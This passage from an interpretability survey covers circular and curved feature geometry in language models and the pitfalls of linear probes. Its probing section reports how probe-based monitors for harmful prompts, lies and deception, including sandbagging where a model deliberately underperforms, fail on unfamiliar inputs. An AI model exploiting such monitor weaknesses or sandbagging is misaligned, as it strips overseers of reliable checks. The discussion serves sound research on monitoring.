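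### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. An autoencoder needs at least two active latents to rebuild an arbitrary point in a plane from two directions, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers reasoned that the autoencoder would instead learn many latents with similar decoder directions, spread over the plane. So they grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction.

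This method produced 1,000 groups in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On the two scores combined, the group for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the 20th century 15th, and the one for months 28th. In all three, the values appeared in calendar order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

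They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. For the weekdays, they fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

where k is the number of the day. In a question about Monday, they could then substitute the point for Friday and set the rest of that token's activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a Friday question. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

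The plane therefore carries the identity of the day to later layers. GPT-2 also has a circle, but it answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions, so a circle can exist without being much use for this task. The experiment also doesn't show how the models that succeed add two days to Monday. They might rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, or do something else with it.

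### Adding on several clocks

Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic add by rotating points on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a version of this method in three language models doing ordinary addition with numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the whole shape a helix because a line combined with a circle makes one.

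Each circle works like a clock face that the numbers go round once every T steps. On the clock with T = 10, the number 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5, the last digit of 15. On the clock with T = 100, the angles are 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, and their sum of 54 degrees corresponds to 15. The slow clock gives the rough size of the answer, and the fast ones sharpen it. A network can find the new position by multiplying coordinates, since

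cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in the middle layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix description by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation with the helix fitted to the right number. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation, 6.13 for the nine leading principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, so the activations contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

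Llama 3.1 8B also uses these decimal clocks for calendar arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as what month is six months after August. The model represented the token "August" on a circle of months, but in layer 18, at the last token, it combined the two inputs as 6 + 8 = 14. Later layers converted 14 to February, and a circle for the answer first appeared at that token in layers 22 to 25.

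Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the activation between prompts. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied it from the August question into a plain sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers although both mean September, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a number from 1 to 12. In layer 18, 28 neurons did most of the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%.

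This fits with the earlier interventions on weekdays, because replacing Monday with Friday changes the answer however the model then does the addition. Llama 3.1 8B uses the circle of months to identify the starting month, and other circles, with periods suited to decimal numbers, to do the arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

### Counting characters in a line

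*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks a quantity that does not repeat, the number of characters since the last line break. In text wrapped to a fixed width, the model has to predict whether the next word still fits on the line. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep count of the characters and compare the count with the width of earlier lines.

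Gurnee and colleagues averaged a language model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 in a line of text. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation. Replacing only this six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. A linear probe on an early layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

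They give two reasons why a single direction would not work. First, to keep 150 counts distinguishable despite noise, the vectors for high counts would have to be enormously longer than those for low ones. Second, attention heads compare the count with the line width by taking dot products. If count and width each lay along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to count times width, so it would rise steadily with both and would not show when the line is nearly full.

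A curve makes the comparison possible because an attention head can rotate it. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that line up each count with a slightly larger width, so the dot product peaks just before the end of the line, whatever the width. The cosine between the count and width vectors was at most about 0.25 before the rotation, and nearly 1 afterwards for the pairs that the head lines up. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they separate distances that a single head could not.

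The model uses a strongly curved representation to compare two counts, but a much flatter one in its late layers, where it decides whether the next word fits. There, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

### Degrees of belief

Probabilities also vary continuously. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than track the probability of each hidden state, updating it after every token. These probabilities make up the belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point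 in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The pairs of numbers that networks kept for separate processes, described in the previous section, are positions in such triangles.

For one of the processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for it in the transformer's 64-dimensional activations and found a two-dimensional subspace whose structure closely matched the fractal. The match held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

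They also used a process in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

Beliefs fit part of the sparse sum surprisingly well. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the corners of the triangle, the position for a belief is

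p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

This is a sum with one vector for each of the three hidden states. But the coefficients always add up to 1, so they can't be statistically independent. A network that is uncertain about the hidden state also needs all three vectors at once, so the features are neither sparse nor simply on or off.

The evidence from large language models is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for groups of latents that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It explains that latents can form such a shape just by covering different regions of one variable, without representing any mixture of possibilities. Only one group had support from both a predictive and a causal test.

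### Sequences stored by magnitude

In all the cases so far, each concept has its own small subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks in which concepts have no subspace of their own. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. A separate direction for each of the 30 possible symbols in each position would require 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions.

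These networks gave each symbol the same direction in every position and marked the position by magnitude. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and each position has a tenth of the magnitude of the one before, the sequence A, B, A becomes (1.01, 0.1), and A, B, B becomes (1, 0.11). To repeat the first sequence, a network identifies A as the largest component and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), where B is largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the layers in order. No direction represents "the third symbol is A", because the direction for A is also used when A is the first symbol.

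To find out which networks worked this way, the researchers tried three methods of changing one symbol in the stored sequence. The table shows how often each method made the network repeat the altered sequence correctly.

| Change to the stored vector | 64 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a subspace for that position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| Replace subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
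| Add the difference between the two symbols' vectors, scaled to the position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The scaled change also works in the largest network, which has a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network lacks such subspaces. In the smallest networks, though, no other change worked, and linear probes could not recover the sequence.

This is the clearest case against one direction per feature, although even here the stored vector is a sum of symbol vectors. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to language models. An onion representation suits a task that reads items back in order, but it doesn't allow direct access to an item in the middle. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop something similar because they also have to fit a lot of information into few dimensions, but they did not test this.

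### Why representations curve

Word statistics can account for many of the circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them. Each row in a table of these co-occurrences is then the row above shifted by one place. Multiplying such a table by a wave that rises and falls once a year, such as cos(2πk/12) for month k, gives the same wave scaled by some factor, and the matching sine wave is scaled by the same factor.

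The eigenvectors of the table are therefore waves. Word vectors such as word2vec's approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of word co-occurrence, so each month's main coordinates are a cosine and a sine, which place the months on a circle. Higher-frequency waves contribute smaller coordinates, which appear as ripples in further dimensions. For a sequence that does not wrap around, such as historical years, a similar argument gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors and in the activations of a large language model.

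The circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found in Wikipedia word counts fits this account. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others, and this was enough to produce the circle.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, take a more general approach. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as years or hues. They assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value, and that similarity falls with distance. For two values a short distance d apart, their assumption amounts to

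cosine similarity ≈ 1 − c × d²

for some constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, here 2c × d², so the vectors lie √(2c) × d apart. This factor is the same everywhere on the curve. Adding up many short steps then shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, which is their main theorem. Distance in a straight line across the curve need not be.

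*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about people's ages, distance along the curve of activations had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the corresponding curve of output probabilities. The correlation was only 0.36 for straight-line distance between activations.

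Modell and colleagues also suggest that a network might bend a curve further than it has to because the extra dimensions let later layers read more functions of the same value. If the years of a century lay on a straight line, any linear readout would only rise or only fall from 1900 to 1999. A readout that responds most strongly to 1950 needs another dimension, such as one for the square of the year.

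Unlike Karkada and colleagues' explanation, this one depends on the curve being useful. Word statistics are enough to explain GPT-2's circle of months, which contributed very little to its calendar arithmetic. The curve for line length is more likely to be useful. Character counts are not words in the text, so word co-occurrence doesn't directly explain the curve, and Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation that relies on it.

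### What remains of the sparse sum

A network can add a point in a circle's plane to the rest of an activation just as it can add a step along a direction. Engels and colleagues accordingly revised the sparse sum by giving each feature its own low-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others, instead of a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, who also plotted curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour, write the same idea as

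x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ

where each m is a point on the curve or surface of one of the k concepts active in the input. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, this is the original sparse sum again.

Circles and curves are compatible with addition and with sparsity across concepts, but they refute the claim that each feature has one direction and one coefficient. How much this matters depends partly on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace. Csordás and colleagues report that Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy models of superposition, considers representation by directions more important than whether a feature has only one dimension. By that standard, the onion described by Csordás and colleagues is a much more serious counterexample than the circle of weekdays.

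### One curve or many narrow features

One way to keep one direction per feature is to describe a curve as a series of narrow features, each covering a short stretch. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features for the character count in a sparse dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, one was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and their weighted sums closely reproduced the average activations for all 150 counts.

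Reconstruction alone is not enough to choose between these descriptions. The curve is simpler because it replaces ten activation strengths with one position, and many interactions between count features and width features with one rotation. That is a good reason to use it, but the model's weights and activations are the same under both descriptions. A better test is whether ordinary inputs produce activations between the supposed values, and whether those activations lead to intermediate behaviour.

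Engels and colleagues found that the weekdays form clusters on a circle with nothing between them, but also that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Explicit clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those caused by phrases about time.

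In another experiment, the model predicted the hour at which a train leaves on a given day. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent time of day, but outside that plane.

When a sentence was uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, rather than falling between them. They moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the context often shifted all seven days together, and seven clusters remained after Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift.

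Moving an early-layer activation steadily around the circle also changed the output unevenly, slowly near each day and quickly in between. In a late layer the change was smoother, which may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues, who intervened there, saw gradual transitions between days. Changing an activation close to the output changes the probabilities fairly directly, so a smooth response there is weak evidence that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

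Weekdays therefore look more like seven separate features with overlapping vectors than like one continuous variable. This makes the best-known circle a poor example of continuity, although it still shows that related values can share a plane. The result is less likely to hold for line length, where probe estimates are typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts blur together instead of forming clusters. Weekdays are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet repeated their tests on a continuous concept such as colour.

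## Probing: what a probe's direction means when concepts are correlated

Researchers often treat a linear probe's weights as the direction along which the model represents a concept. But if the concept tends to occur with others, the weights usually mix several concepts, and the probe's accuracy does not show this.

### From labels to a direction

The negative examples used to train a probe limit what it can show. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that someone is a politician. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that if all the texts are names of people, the result can't distinguish a feature for politicians from one for anything political. If the negative examples are random words, the result can't distinguish a feature for politicians from one for people in general.

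The researcher then fits the probe's weights to the activations, usually by logistic regression. A perfect fit to the training data means little, because an activation often has more entries than there are training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an image network, with 100 images for each, and every probe classified all its training images correctly. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out inputs, or the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round has an AUROC of 0.

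High held-out accuracy shows only that the label is linearly readable on inputs like those in the training set. Concluding that the probe's weights are the concept's own direction also requires assuming that the concept varied separately from everything else the model represents across that set.

### How one concept leaks into the probe for another

Take two concepts, A and B, each of which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Their correlation is r, so they agree on a share (1 + r)/2 of the inputs. The activation is

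h = A a + B b + noise

where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors and the noise is normally distributed, with variance s in every dimension. This model keeps the two concepts as separate as it can. They are geometrically independent and lack only statistical independence.

The difference in means is the simplest probe for A. When A is +1, B averages r, and when A is −1, B averages −r. Subtracting the two average activations gives

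2a + 2r b

When r = 0.5, the direction contains half as much of b as of a, so the leak from B, measured as the ratio of b's weight to a's, is 0.5.

Least squares instead chooses the weights that bring the reading closest to A on average. The solution is the inverse of the covariance matrix of h, multiplied by the covariance of h with A. In the plane of a and b, the matrix has 1 + s on its diagonal and r elsewhere, and the covariances with A are 1 and r. The weights come out proportional to 1 + s − r² on a and rs on b, so the leak is

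rs / (1 + s − r²)

For r = 0.5 and s = 1, the leak is 0.29. Without noise it is zero, because the reading along a gives A exactly and B adds no information. With noise, the reading along a is uncertain, so B provides further evidence about A. As the noise grows, the leak approaches r, which is its value for the difference in means.

The table shows how often each direction classifies A correctly when s = 1 and the threshold is zero. The directions come from data with r = 0.5, and the last two columns show their accuracy on data with other correlations.

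| Direction | Leak from B | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Least squares | 0.29 | 86% | 82% | 79% |
| Difference in means | 0.5 | 85% | 79% | 73% |

On data like the training set, both leaking directions are more accurate than the correct one, so a researcher who picks the most accurate probe will pick a leaking one. The difference in means lies 27 degrees from a, yet its accuracy differs from a's by only about one percentage point. The leak becomes visible in accuracy only when the probes are tested on data with a different correlation.

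The leak also depends on how strongly the model writes each concept. If it writes B at twice the strength of A, the difference in means becomes 2a + 4r b. With r = 0.5, its reading is proportional to A + 2B, so the probe follows B whenever A and B disagree. If the model doesn't represent A at all, both methods return the direction b. With little noise, this "probe for A" is still right 75% of the time when r = 0.5 and 95% of the time when r = 0.9.

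### Tests for a probe that reads something else

A long-standing objection to probing is that a probe could learn the task itself instead of reading what the model already represents. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) traces this objection to a 2019 paper by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who proposed control tasks as a check. A control task gives each word a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. If the probe does much better on the real task than on the control, memorisation doesn't explain its success. The leaking probes in the table would pass this check easily, because random labels have no correlates and a control task therefore can't detect that a probe relies on one.

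Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a more direct test. For example, they trained a probe for horses and collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples and tested it on images of horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way reached 74% accuracy without any examples of the concept in their training data, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes for a concept was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

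They conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlates such as typical backgrounds. The comparison probably overstates the correlates' contribution, because the second probe was trained on mistakes selected by the original one. Even if the original probe responded only to horses, its mistakes would be images whose noise happened to point in the horse direction, and a probe trained on them would still recover part of that direction. The experiment does show that a probe trained without any examples of the concept can reach 74% accuracy.

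### When the correlation changes

Companies and researchers want to use probes to monitor language models for harmful requests or deception, which means using them on inputs unlike the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven models. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unseen sets.

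To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the same prompts were rephrased. The probes had relied heavily on the phrasing of instructions, which was correlated with harmfulness in the training data. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

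The very low detection rates do not necessarily mean that the probes rank prompts badly, because a probe can rank them well and still miss nearly all the harmful ones if its threshold is wrong for the new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds do not transfer between datasets. Its probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, so they detected more than individual words. On an independent set, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. In the same paper, probes moved from a base model to two models derived from it kept a similar AUROC, although the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Here too, a good score only loosely constrains the direction.

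Lie detection gives the clearest case of a correlate outweighing the intended concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther. Existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But the system prompt alone also revealed whether an answer was true, so the researchers placed both true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. They also built a test in which the true answer always broke an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the response being tested is either (13), which is true but breaks the instruction, or [11], which is false but follows it. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

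| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role-play prompt | True answers break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
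| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC near zero means that the probe tracks obedience more strongly than truth, like the probe whose reading was A + 2B. The last row shows a new probe, for which von Klinski and colleagues added training examples where the false answer was the obedient one. This breaks the correlation in the data. The probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training data targeted this problem. Its 0.98 in the role-play test is better evidence, because the training data contained no such roles. Other correlates surely remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for known correlates but scored 0.17 in the role-play test.

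A probe can fail under new conditions even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on the sandbagging data. They then used labelled sandbagging examples to choose 14 principal components of the activations, and fitted the weights on role-play data alone. This probe reached 0.832. The role-play data could therefore support a direction that transfers, but ordinary training had found a different one. Finding the right components without labels is harder. When Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose components based on descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the AUROC rose only to 0.662 on sandbagging, although it rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading.

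*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes worked on each type of data when trained on it, but the relation between activations and correctness changed from one type to another. In such cases the concept may have no common direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) takes this view of deception. A single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. The pair of instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Some failures may come more from the model than from correlated concepts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations,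 which are also difficult for language models.

### Probes that may use only a few units

In sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues limit a probe to at most k neurons by allowing at most k non-zero weights. They probe the neurons inside a model's MLPs because the non-linear step there acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. They first keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between the positive and negative examples. For small k, they can then find the provably best subset of these. For larger k, they repeatedly refit the probe and drop the neurons with the smallest weights.

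This adds the assumption that a few neurons suffice to read the concept. If the concept has its own neuron, sparsity removes the leak, but if it doesn't, the probe may read only the correlated concept. In the example with A and B, suppose that a and b are single neurons. The averages differ by 2 on A's neuron and by 2r on B's, so a probe with one neuron picks A's, and the leak disappears. But if the model spreads A evenly over 100 neurons, the averages differ by only 0.2 on each. With r = 0.5, they differ by 1 on B's neuron, so the probe would pick that neuron and read only B.

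Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found some features represented by a single neuron and others spread across several. In the middle layers, some neurons responded almost only to one context, such as French text. Switching off the French neuron raised the smallest model's prediction error on French by 8% and hardly affected other text. In an early layer, no single neuron isolated "social security". Three neurons each responded to it and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked.

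But needing several neurons to detect a concept doesn't prove superposition. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because the model has separate features for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A high score for one neuron doesn't settle what it represents, either. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified scientific paper titles almost perfectly in their probing data, yet titles made up less than half of its activations on ordinary text. Most of the rest were section headings, which are too rare to show up among random negative examples.

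A probe can also be trained on the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of on raw activations. If the latents correspond to separate concepts, a probe that combines a few of them should need less data and rely less on correlated concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was a logistic regression on the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

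The latent probes won on 2.2% of the tasks. They brought no overall gain with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the researchers had expected them to help. On a sample of 60 tasks, the latent probes won 19.6% of the time when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of only its value on the last token. Their win rate fell to 8.7% once the probes on raw activations could also use the whole text.

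Latent probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the inputs changed. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUROC by only 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, so they were not the main problem. The relevant latent itself combined the concept with a language.

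Latents make some correlates easier to notice. On a task of distinguishing human-written from AI-written text, one of the best latents responded mostly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then noticed that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They found the same flaw in the dataset with an ordinary probe, by looking at the tokens on which it was most active. Their results are evidence against using these autoencoders to build better probes, but they don't show that the latents are useless for exploring a dataset.

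### Removing a concept

If a probe finds a concept's direction, removing that direction from the activations should remove the concept. Researchers use this method to make classifiers ignore attributes such as gender, and to test whether a model relies on a concept. In null-space projection, they train a probe, remove the component of every activation along the probe's weights, train a new probe on the resulting activations, and repeat until a new probe can no longer predict the concept.

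Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can remove the wrong thing even under favourable conditions. They consider probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when it trains for long enough on separable data. Take four activations, written as (A's coordinate, B's coordinate):

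- A present: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- A absent: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally increases the margin to 1.41, so the probe gives B as much weight as A. This happens because B agrees with A on the hard examples, where A is weak. Least squares gives the same answer here. There is no noise in the usual sense, but the varying strength of A has a similar effect.

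Kumar and colleagues then applied null-space projection to text classifiers that they had trained not to use the unwanted concept. Removing the concept should not have affected their accuracy, but one classifier, which judged whether two sentences contradict each other, did no better than chance whenever its task was correlated with the concept. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because in an artificial task the classifier relied on the concept more after some rounds of removal than before. A researcher who saw the accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that the original classifier had used the concept. Kumar and colleagues also found that adversarial removal, which trains the representation to defeat a probe, did not remove the concepts completely.

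*LEACE* (2023) avoids the repeated probes. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, by any convex measure of error, exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. It then derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to measuring each activation with the least-squares probe and subtracting a matching amount along the difference in means. In the example with A and B and no noise, the reading is A and the subtraction is A(a + r b), which leaves (B − rA) b. With r = 0.5, the four kinds of input end up here:

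| A | B | Share of inputs | Coefficient of b after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | −1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −0.5 |

The average is zero for both values of A, as the theorem requires, so logistic regression would learn nothing about A. But a non-linear classifier can still recover A perfectly because all four coefficients differ. Even a threshold set by hand at zero gets A right 75% of the time, because plain accuracy is not a convex measure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns more generally that non-linear predictors and some linear rankings can still pick up a concept when the averages are equal.

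The erasure has also changed B, whose coefficient is now too small when the concepts agree and too large when they don't. This was unavoidable because B by itself predicts A 75% of the time. Deleting only a would have removed the model's own feature for A and left B intact, but A would still have been partly predictable from B. When concepts are correlated, a researcher has to choose between removing the model's feature for a concept and removing all linear information about that concept. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes similar damage in image generation, where erasing an object or style degrades other concepts, particularly correlated ones or those whose directions overlap.

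### How many features linear probes can read

In the example with cat and happy, the probe for cat read only cat, although its weights lay 45 degrees from the cat direction. Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature. They add one long vector to each of these to get the feature directions, and a different long vector to each to get the probes. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature and its own probe have a cosine of about 0.1. Every probe still works, because the two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the feature directions and probes have a length close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each probe must point almost along its feature.

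Their bounds on width, which grow roughly with k² for k active features, come from adding up interference. If every probe has a dot product below ε/k with every other feature's direction, k active features can shift a reading by at most ε. Random directions meet this condition in about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions, where m is the number of features. A million on-or-off features with ten active would need about 22,000 dimensions to keep errors below 0.5. A billion features with ten active would need only about 33,000, but a million with 20 active would need about 88,000. The required width therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total.

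The lower bound, which grows almost as fast, also applies to yes-or-no classification, so adding an offset and a non-linear step after the probe doesn't help much. These figures are for the worst case, where readings must be accurate for every possible combination of k features. Typical interference is much smaller because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, and correlations between features rule out many combinations.

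### Reading a position on a circle

The bounds count features that each have a single coefficient, but months or weekdays on a circle need two numbers. A single linear output on a circle rises along one side and falls along the other, so it takes nearly every value twice. Suppose that the 12 months are evenly spaced around a circle and a researcher fits one linear output to the numbers 1 to 12. The best fit gives both January and June a reading of 5.5, and both July and December 7.5. It explains 63% of the variance, which could easily pass for a noisy but linear representation of the month. (Twelve separate yes-or-no probes would work, because a straight line can cut off any one point of the circle from the rest.)

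A circular probe has two linear outputs, like the map Engels and colleagues fitted for weekdays. For month k, one output estimates sin(2πk/12) and the other cos(2πk/12), and the pair gives the angle. December and January therefore get neighbouring angles. Feucht and colleagues fitted their circular probes to five principal components, which helps when there are few examples.

Cyclic concepts usually have few examples. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) notes that a probe can train on only six of the seven weekdays if one is held out for testing. It reports high accuracy for weekdays and months in all the models it studied. A linear map from activation vectors with thousands of entries can fit any six points in general position exactly, so only the prediction for the held-out day counts as evidence.

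Each of the two outputs is an ordinary linear probe, so it can also pick up other concepts. When Mistral 7B answered the questions that add days to a weekday, Engels and colleagues could not see a circle for the answer in the leading principal components of its activations, because the starting day and the number of days also affected the activations. The circle appeared only after they fitted and subtracted the contributions of those two inputs.

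## Dictionary learning: when sparse features can be recovered

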